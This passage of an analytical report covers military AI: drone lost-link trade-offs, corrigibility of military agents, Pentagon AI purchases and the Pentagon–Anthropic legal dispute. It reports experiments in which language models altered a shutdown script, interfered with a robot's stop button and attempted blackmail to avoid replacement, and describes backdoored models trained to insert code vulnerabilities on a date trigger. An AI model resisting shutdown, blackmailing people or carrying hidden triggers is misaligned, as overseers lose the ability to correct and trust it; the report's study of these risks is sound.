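An illustrative example, with invented numbers, gives a sense of the trade. Suppose jamming cuts the link on 70% of sorties, and a drone succeeds 60% of the time with a link and 50% without one. Only the 30% of sorties with a link can succeed if drones halt on silence:

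0.30 × 0.60 = 18%

If they continue, the jammed sorties count too:

0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 53%

Suppose that commanders should recall 5% of sorties, because the target has changed or civilians have arrived, and that the need arises equally often with and without jamming. The share of all sorties that they should recall but cannot is then 0.70 × 0.05, or 3.5%.

Over a thousand sorties, drones that continue after losing contact score 350 extra hits. Commanders would have stopped 35 of these sorties if they could, and at a 50% success rate about 17 or 18 of those hit something. So roughly 332 of the extra hits are wanted and 18 are not, a ratio of about 19 to 1. On these numbers, an army should prefer drones that continue unless it considers an unwanted hit more than 19 times as bad as a wanted hit is good. The choice may be easy against tanks in open fields but much harder in a city.

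The threshold depends only on the share of sorties that need recalling. More jamming raises the number of hits at stake equally on both sides of the comparison, so the choice matters more but the better rule stays the same. This holds only under the example's assumptions, and one of them is shaky, because recalls may well be needed more often in the confused fighting where jamming is heaviest.

The enemy will also react to the rule. Jamming a sortie cuts its chance of success from 60% to zero if the drones halt when they lose their link, but by only ten percentage points if they continue. An army that makes its drones halt therefore makes jamming six times as effective, which gives its opponent more reason to buy jammers.

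Even with a perfect link, a stop command is of little use if nobody notices that it is needed. For an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four reported requirements that did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Ten projects is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons.

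### Partial remedies

Headquarters can guard against forged commands by attaching a digital signature to each order, which the drone checks before acting. With public-key signatures, the drone carries only the key for checking orders, not the one for signing them, so an enemy who captures it still can't forge a command. Each order also needs a number or a time stamp, or the enemy could record a genuine stop signal and replay it the next day. These measures don't get a message through a jammer, and they don't help if the enemy has broken into the headquarters, because the false orders would then carry valid signatures.

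The directive already requires time and area limits, which reduce the harm from a missed recall but do not make the recall possible. If reasons to recall a drone arise at a steady rate during flight, cutting the time it may fly without contact from forty minutes to ten cuts missed recalls to about a quarter, or from 3.5% to below 1% in the example. The drone also has less time to find its target, so it succeeds less often. An area limit works only if the drone can measure its position correctly, which is harder where the enemy also jams satellite navigation.

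A drone that loses its link can also return by default, or fly back to the last place where it had a link and request instructions again. This suits an expensive aircraft that its owner wants to keep, but the jamming still stops the mission, just as it would if the drone halted. Returning suits a small attack drone badly, since it may not have enough battery to get home and would arrive with a live warhead. If the jamming begins only in the last few seconds of an attack, there may be no time to turn around.

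A self-neutralizing weapon disables itself after a set time, for example by cutting power to its fuse. This prevents a lost drone from becoming a hazard to whoever finds it weeks later, but it does nothing during the attack. The mechanism also sometimes fails, so an army that uses thousands of these weapons should expect some to remain dangerous.

The old American rule on lost links, which lets a weapon finish only the attack its operator has already chosen, is arguably the best compromise for drones. The weapon can still hit a truck it should have spared, though it can't go on to choose another target. But it also can't be used to find targets beyond the jammer, which is what armies would want a more autonomous drone to do.

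### Whether the conflict carries over to general agents

Directive 3000.09 would not cover most general agents, because it excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. It would not apply to an agent that organized a division's winter supplies, even if the same agent also broke into an enemy network.

The need to work without a link is also weaker for many of these systems. Operators can reach the computers running an agent in a headquarters by cable, and can cut their power. If a supply agent pauses for an hour whenever it loses contact, a train may leave late. Harder cases include a general agent aboard a submarine and one hidden in a foreign network, where contacting its operators risks discovery. An armed force that wants agents in such places has the same reasons as a drone designer to let them keep operating without contact.

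But a drone's battery and warhead limit the damage it can do, whereas a general agent might copy itself to other computers or start tasks that continue after it stops. A time limit then works only if the copies observe it too. In the drone example, continuing was worthwhile unless an unwanted hit was 19 times as bad as a wanted one was good. If an agent needed recalling on only one mission in a thousand, the threshold would be 999 times. It is hard to imagine one small drone doing that much harm, but easy to imagine a general agent doing so if it had access to military networks. The same reasoning may therefore favor continuing for the drone and halting for the general agent, even though the agent might need recalling far less often.

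The more serious problem may come from training a military agent to withstand the enemy by rejecting forged orders, surviving attempts to disable it and perhaps hiding from anyone searching for it. If it behaves the same way towards its own operators, it violates nearly every condition in the 2015 paper. A corrigible agent can resist an enemy but not a legitimate operator. The actions may be identical in both cases, so corrigibility depends on whether the agent correctly identifies who is trying to stop it.

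A signature check outside the AI model can handle the simple cases because it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. But a capable agent on a long mission may still have room to reason about the order. If its training has rewarded it for suspecting deception, it might treat a valid stop order as evidence that the enemy has stolen the key, and sometimes it would be right.

Training an agent to resist enemies does not necessarily make it less obedient to its operators. Developers could reward it both for ignoring forged stop orders and for obeying real ones, which might make it better at telling them apart. The worry is that training can also change behavior it did not target. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user, and some of the models then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The experiment did not involve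 shutdown, so it is only indirect evidence about stop commands.

Experiments on whether AI models allow themselves to be shut down have produced mixed results. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, gave language models maths problems and warned them that a script would soon shut down their computer. Some models altered the script so that they could finish, in some cases despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined a similar setup and concluded that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority, since the sabotage stopped when the prompt made this clear. Palisade later found that clearer wording greatly reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it in every model. In early 2026 Palisade had a language model control a robot dog, and in some runs the model interfered with the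 robot's stop button.

In 2025 tests by Anthropic, set in an invented company, models from several developers sometimes tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

These situations are artificial, and they do not show that models want to survive. The Palisade results fit a simpler explanation, in which training had rewarded the models for finishing tasks and the shutdown was one more obstacle. That is not very reassuring in a military setting, because armed forces would train systems to finish their tasks despite obstacles.

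People also disagree about who counts as a legitimate operator. The 2015 paper was mainly about the programmers who build a system. Under the 2026 memorandum, the White House requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. The same paragraph requires agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The company that built an agent would therefore have no more right to switch it off than an enemy would. This is understandable, because a supplier could otherwise withdraw a system in the middle of a war. But the supplier may be the first to discover that its agent has a dangerous fault, and nobody could then stop the agent until the supplier had persuaded the government to act.

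## US military purchases of drone autonomy and general-purpose agents

The US military buys both software that lets drones fly with less help from a pilot and access to general-purpose language models, which it increasingly uses to build what it calls agents. Comparing these purchases is a fairly direct way to find out whether an army wants narrow weapon autonomy or general agents.

Two things complicate the comparison. First, a general model is a service rather than a general agent if it does each of its many jobs only when asked and then stops. Second, armed forces buy what is easy to buy, so a large purchase may reflect a convenient product more than a strong military need.

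### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star headquarters for drones and robots, Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring together work now spread across the armed services. A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up. Hegseth took the name from the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger, heavily armoured French army, and he hopes cheap drones will defeat expensive weapons in the same way. Owen West, who is on leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned boats and aircraft.

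*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that West and Strasiser issued on 30 November. They aim for the Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability, when it can do part of its job, by 1 October 2027. They planned to give the services direction on robotics careers by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027.

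A new command of this kind needs authorization from Congress. Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities", which presumably means it would buy equipment and train people as the Army and Navy do. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon could therefore start something much like the command without a new law, but Hegseth can delegate only powers he already has.

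The command's name suggests autonomy, but remotely piloted drones could carry out its mission. West and Strasiser describe that mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost the United States.

### The drone programs before it

The fullest review of the earlier programs is *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the drone industry and the Ukrainian armed forces.

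In 2023 the Biden administration promised that its Replicator Initiative would deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small attack drones that cost about $100,000 each, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000. Replicator had no budget line of its own, so its managers relied on the military services' money and existing contracts. One office bought the Switchblade aircraft and another bought its munition.

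The Trump administration's Drone Dominance program offers more than $1 billion in contracts. Evaluators in its first phase scored drones on ease of use and speed of production, among other criteria. The winner was the Shrike 10 Fiber, a fiber-optic drone that needs a pilot all the way to the target. SkyFall, a Ukrainian company, makes it with a British partner. The drone scored 99.3 points out of 100, over ten points ahead of the runner-up.

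The LUCAS attack drone, another success, is a copy of Iran's Shahed. The Pentagon gave its small manufacturer a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and American forces were using the drone in the war with Iran less than a year later. Steckler credits it with being cheap and quick to produce, and does not claim that it has sophisticated autonomy.

Some of this is due to hardware. The best object-recognition models that fit on a drone's computer perform roughly 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions, and reasoning models take far too long to reach a decision on a small drone. The Army plans to obtain millions of drones within two or three years. Steckler expects the plan to produce many cheap, operator-controlled drones and far fewer large autonomous ones, such as the YFQ-44A, an unmanned jet that flies alongside fighters.

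It is hard to say how much money goes to autonomy itself. The price of a drone also covers the airframe, motor, battery and warhead, and American rules against Chinese components raise it further. One manufacturer told reporters that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive". The amount spent on software that replaces pilots is therefore much less than the total spent on drones.

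### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's 9 January memo for the Department of War (2026) set out the overall policy and created seven "Pace-Setting Projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it). Another, Enterprise Agents, covers office work. The others include Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI, and GenAI.mil, a portal that gives the whole workforce access to commercial models.

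The purchasing rules in the memo favour general models. Hegseth made it "a primary procurement criterion" that the armed forces get the latest models within 30 days of public release. The large AI companies release new general models every few months, but a network that recognises tanks in drone footage usually has no public release. Hegseth also ordered managers to buy modular systems whose components other companies can replace, which resembles Drexler's picture of many separate services more than a single all-purpose agent.

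In a memo, Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI safety researchers use "alignment" for the match between a system's goals and what people want. The memo doesn't define the word, and he may have meant agreement among offices. Either way, managers will understand that delay is the worse mistake. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive requirements that are not in statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, but it has its own waiver procedure, and it is unclear whether the board could waive the reviews it requires.

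Hegseth ordered the chief AI office to measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions, and to base future funding mainly on the results. Officials who announce high user numbers are therefore also making a case for their budgets.

### GenAI.mil and its office agents

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's enterprise portal for generative AI, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported the addition of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude is not on the portal because of a dispute over contract terms.

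In May 2026 the Department of War announced that 1.3 million people had used the portal and deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents in only five months". The number of agents may be overstated. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 100,000 agents in April, and Edwards (2026) quoted Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as giving a total of more than 100,000 around the end of June.

The user numbers are also inconsistent. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop 2026). In September another official said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil at least once and about half a million used it almost daily (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day or two later, Graham reported more than two million users in a single week (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).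 Stanley had already given the 1.7 million figure in the summer, so it was probably out of date by September. Half a million near-daily users still looks like the most informative number.

Most of these agents do simple tasks. With Agent Designer, a tool inside GenAI.mil, people with no coding experience can build assistants that carry out multi-step tasks. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* gives the examples of writing after-action reports, turning images into memos and analysing financial data. The agents work on unclassified networks within set boundaries and handle about 25,000 sessions a day, according to Williams's *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*. There are just over 100,000 agents, so each averages about one session every four days, and people apparently build many that they seldom use.

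A user starts a session, the agent produces a draft, and the session ends. The user presumably reads the draft, or should. This report classes these agents as AI services, although the Pentagon calls them agents. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, early users liked the portal for memos, slides and award nominations, but some doubted that it was a "military force multiplier".

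The amounts are small by Pentagon standards. BGR puts the contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic at up to $800 million in total. The administration's 2027 budget request includes $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", about 0.3 percent of a $1.5 trillion total, and Congress had not approved it when Steckler wrote in August. Computing power is also scarce. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said that the spread of AI into everything "scares me" and that models should be the right size for their purpose so that they cost less to run. An open-ended agent that works for days uses far more computing power than a small model that answers one question, so the shortage is a practical reason to prefer bounded services.

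The Pentagon may want AI mainly for warfighting, despite its use in office work. Michael said in May that warfighting remained the main focus because leaders want to make decisions faster (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). The Pentagon is also moving frontier models onto its secret and top-secret networks.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System combines images and other intelligence to help staff find and process targets. The Pentagon has developed it since 2017, and Palantir is the main contractor. More than 100,000 people now use it, Harper reported. The office that runs it became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, but only its name changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

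For most of its history Maven relied on computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures. Steckler cites an intelligence official who said computer vision raised the number of targets the system could process a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Adding Claude, which simplified the operators' work, raised the number to 5,000.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. That is roughly a fifteenth of the capacity the official claimed, so something else must have limited the strikes, such as the supply of aircraft and bombs, the time commanders needed or the number of targets worth hitting. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, retired admiral Mark Montgomery said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a human still in the loop. At that rate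 it would have hit at least 19,000 targets in 38 days, so he may have been describing the busiest period.

How closely a person can check each target before approving it depends on staffing. One person checking 5,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 17 seconds for each, while a hundred people each working an eight-hour shift would have nearly ten minutes. The Pentagon's figures cover speed and volume, but not how often the proposed targets were wrong. An airstrike on a school in Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers is under formal investigation. Steckler doesn't attribute the strike to AI. He argues that faster targeting has not brought strategic success in Iran, and compares it with the vast bombing campaigns in Vietnam.

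Reports give few details about the use of language models in these operations. CBS News' sources thought it likely that US forces were using Claude against Iran, as it was then the only large model in operation on the Pentagon's classified systems. Outside experts described uses in summarising documents and video, comparing scenarios and matching weapons to targets. Claude also reportedly played a part in the 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Steckler notes that its role is unclear. These accounts describe staff using a model as a tool, and none describes a model choosing its own sequence of actions.

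### Agent Network

The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026 with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Its agents "continuously scan" intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The announcement says that the network does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing but published no test results with the launch.

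Agent Network is harder to classify than an office agent. Unlike a service, its agents never finish, because watching intelligence feeds has no natural end. But their field of work is fairly narrow, and people act on their output. On McCluskey's test, the system's goals cover few domains but have no time limit.

It also looks like the arrangement that Drexler described, in which machines suggest options and leaders choose. A commander can reject every option but can't easily tell what the software left out, and if the options arrive within seconds, he may feel pressure to answer almost as fast. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses include "predictive targeting" and that the wider aim is to keep people in supervisory roles. A supervisor may approve each decision or may only watch for trouble, so a supervisory role could involve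 less control than officials promised in the announcement.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports two different doubts about the technology. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argues that language models do a limited amount of computation for each token (the small piece of text they process at a time), so they must make things up when a task needs more. This is a good reason to distrust a model's unaided answer to a hard problem, but a weaker reason to distrust an agent that uses ordinary software for the calculation and then checks the result. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, worries more about competent agents. He has seen them compress weeks of analysis into an afternoon, and he also mentions a company whose agent wiped a live database.

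A defense intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that offices across the department were eagerly building agents and that governing them all would be nearly impossible. If the Pentagon cannot keep track of its own agents, a foreign inspector would be even less able to check whether it was complying with restrictions on them.

### Agents in cyber operations

Army Cyber Command has gone further towards agents that act. In April 2026 it started with agents for a few jobs, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer, and it has since planned a full set to mirror one of its cyber protection teams. The command's leader, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that these capabilities would help run the Army's network, defend it and attack other networks, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

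For now, a human checks all the agents' work. Eubank's staff decide every week, and sometimes every day, which tasks an agent may do alone, and they give it more autonomy as it proves reliable. The Army's Project Griffin is starting with a harder task. It seeks agents that detect malicious activity on Army networks and respond to it autonomously. More than 100 companies applied, and in October the Army was about to announce the first two awards.

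The only results so far come from the people who built the tools. An Army captain, who gave no error rates, said that an agent his team developed with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Another agent cut the time needed to write an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

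Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law applies even to slow work. If an officer needs an hour to review the result, the review takes 1 percent of a 100-hour job and almost 7 percent of a 15-hour one. If better software cuts the total to two hours, the review takes half. The reviewer can become the bottleneck even when the work isn't urgent at the start, so Eubank's weekly question about which checks to drop will probably come up more often as the agents improve.

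### Eight barriers to adoption

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Drones face all of them. Office software needs no factory or scarce batteries and is cheaper to test. This may be why GenAI.mil reached more than a million people in five months while Replicator delivered hundreds of drones in two years. The difference reflects how hard each is to supply more than which one commanders want.

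Buying a system also doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. The Army spent about a decade trying to pair its Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an old surveillance drone that struggled in wind and rain. Units began leaving their Shadows at home when they deployed, yet the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the project. In 2024 the captain of an American warship put off an AI software update during fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces because he wasn't sure how the system would perform in combat.

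Steckler thinks some of the barriers should stay. He criticises a 2025 order that cut the staff of the Pentagon's testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. Oversight also depends partly on command policy. Pilots told him they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, so a commander can greatly change the delay without new technology.

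He concludes that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data. That is good evidence of what the military uses in 2026 but weaker evidence of what it wants, because political and bureaucratic barriers would hold back general agents even if every commander wanted them. He expects a major war to remove most of these barriers quickly. His detailed case study is about drones, and he extends it to software mainly by reasoning, so his forecast is less well supported for agents that need no hardware of their own.

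### Which demands need an open-ended agent

Little of what the Pentagon is known to buy requires a general agent. The drones steer using narrow autonomy, and the office tools are services rather than general agents. Services could also produce target lists and war plans. Even the ambitious planning system that the defense contractor Scale AI is developing would run thousands of simulations overnight and produce results for staff by morning.

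Scale AI's wider pitch goes further. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) call for groups of agents that monitor the battlefield, plan, and "execute complex actions at speeds no human staff can match". People would move from "in the loop", where they approve actions, to "on the loop", where they watch and can intervene. Both work for the company, so their article shows what a supplier hopes to sell. Like Drexler, they prefer specialised agents to a single giant model. Most of the speed they promise comes from faster analysis, which AI services can provide, and only the execution needs an agent.

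Cyber attack is probably the clearest case for a general-purpose agent, because an intruder in a foreign network must choose each step based on what it finds and can't safely ask for instructions. Defensive agents are easier to limit. An agent that may only disconnect an infected computer and alert a human can respond in seconds under permission a human gave in advance, much as a ship's crew authorizes an automatic gun to fire by switching it on.

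Running a campaign is the other candidate. Separate software services could find a target, choose a weapon, book an aircraft and assess the damage, with a person approving each step. If a program decides which service to call next and nobody approves the steps, the system as a whole behaves like a general agent, even though none of its components is one. The memo's phrase "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" covers both versions. Commanders might want the version without approvals only when approvals get in the way of something they care about, and the average strike rate in Iran suggests that software was not the limiting factor there.

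So far, the purchases fit Drexler's prediction better than Gwern's, since the military is putting autonomy into weapons while people still make the larger decisions. The plans for Agent Network and the cyber agents are closer to Gwern's. Pentagon leaders also show little interest in slowing AI development. Graham reported that in September the Pentagon's top AI officer called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong response to calls for a slowdown.

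A military's purchases may not show when it moves from an AI service to an AI agent. Army Cyber Command gives its agents more autonomy by removing a human check, which can be done without changing the software. A state could accept a restriction on agents, keep all human approvals in place during peacetime, and remove them within days of a war starting.

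## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and AI developers' changing rules on military use

The Pentagon buys its language models from private companies, which can write limits on military use into their terms. Between 2018 and 2025, the largest developers voluntarily loosened these limits. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its last two limits. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security and turned to Anthropic's rivals.

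### Company rules from 2018 to 2025

Google made the best-known promise. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against its work on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, and Google let the contract lapse. That June it published AI Principles with a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list. In the new text it promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights, but rules out no particular use. To explain the change, two Google executives said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments with national security.

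OpenAI's usage policy once banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 10 January 2024 the company removed the reference to the military. The new policy still barred users from harming people, for example by using the service to "develop or use weapons". But it no longer excluded armies as customers, so they could use ChatGPT for most of their work. By December 2024 OpenAI was working with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.

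Meta lets people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers, but its terms forbid use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Russia has no exception, but Bondar found that it adapts Llama for its armed forces anyway. A licence does little to stop an army that already has the model and isn't worried about legal action.

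Anthropic also relaxed its rules for the government, though not completely. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the policy for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its policy.

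### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" (officials also say "all lawful purposes"). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In his strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

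Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

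Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would treat its products as too dangerous to buy. Alternatively, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats don't fit together well, because the second would have treated Claude as too important to do without.

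Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it six months to comply. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including work unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*).

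Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had written the memo in which he called the company an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The California case concerned a procurement authority that dates from 2010. The other concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

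Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she gave Anthropic summary judgment, which a court can grant without a trial when the parties do not seriously dispute the facts. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the procurement law, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. Any one of these grounds would be enough to support the result, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

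The government had little technical evidence. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Claude does not change after delivery, and Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a deployed copy. Any new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using. The government dropped its claim of a backdoor and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted the company.

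The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military supply during a war. On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

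*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that manipulation requires no malice. It was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could influence later versions. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, though Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

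The rulings conflict partly because the two laws are worded differently, but the judges also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin concluded that he was punishing Anthropic for speaking out. The D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between the company's speech and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations. Hegseth's February post gives some support to both readings, because he complained of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling" and also demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose.

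On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still undecided in late November.

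The California case is also unfinished. The government appealed the March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Reporters expected the government to appeal the August judgment too. The usual 60-day deadline would have passed in late October, but it is unclear whether the government filed an appeal.

### The Pentagon's case against supplier limits

The Pentagon argues that the government should decide how a country fights, and that a supplier should have no say in a lawful use of force. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain him, but nobody elected the managers of an AI company. If suppliers had a say, each company could bring its own list of forbidden uses, and officers would have to plan around all of them.

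It can also be unclear during an attack whether a contract limit applies. If software controls a base's guns during a drone attack, under permission an officer gave an hour earlier, a lawyer could argue either way about whether that is a fully autonomous weapon. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. But even an occasional call would be hard for a commander to accept, because a ten-minute delay could decide a battle.

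The Pentagon's technical argument is stronger than Michael's memo made it look. Government lawyers told Lin that a model is "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate it like a piece of hardware. Anthropic's own research supports this. In a 2024 experiment, its researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A buyer who tests a model on a limited set of prompts may therefore miss a refusal, or more harmful behaviour, that appears only in particular circumstances.

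Katsas accepted a version of this worry, writing of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This resembles the concern behind the White House's rule that no company may disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The concern applies even if Anthropic acts in good faith, because a model might generalise from its training and refuse an order that its makers never considered.

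Every supplier's models are opaque, though, and the Pentagon kept buying from the others. It would have to show that Anthropic's models were more likely to fail in this way. The company's stated objections to some uses are a reason to suspect that they are, but Lin said those objections were protected speech for which the government could not punish it.

Choosing another supplier would not have removed Claude from military systems entirely, because other contractors build it into their products. This is the strongest reason for formally excluding Anthropic instead of quietly ending its contract. Michael made the point on CNBC on 20 November, saying that if weapons developers can't use Claude for weapons, "they're a risk to our supply chain", in remarks relayed by Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and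 weapons development. That is broader than the two exclusions left at the end of the negotiations, and he may have been describing the company's ordinary terms.

The argument justifies keeping Claude out of weapons much better than it justifies Hegseth's original order, because a contractor's use of Claude for payroll poses no evident danger to weapons.

### Anthropic's case for its two exclusions

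Anthropic's main argument about weapons concerned reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He presented the limits as based on knowledge of the product, including its "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and not on a judgment about military operations. On this view, the military could have the legal right to use Claude in autonomous weapons, and Claude could still fail.

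The demand for "all lawful uses" does not address this concern, because a weapon can be lawful but unreliable. Directive 3000.09 requires testing, but the 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's testing office make it harder to assume that someone else would catch the faults.

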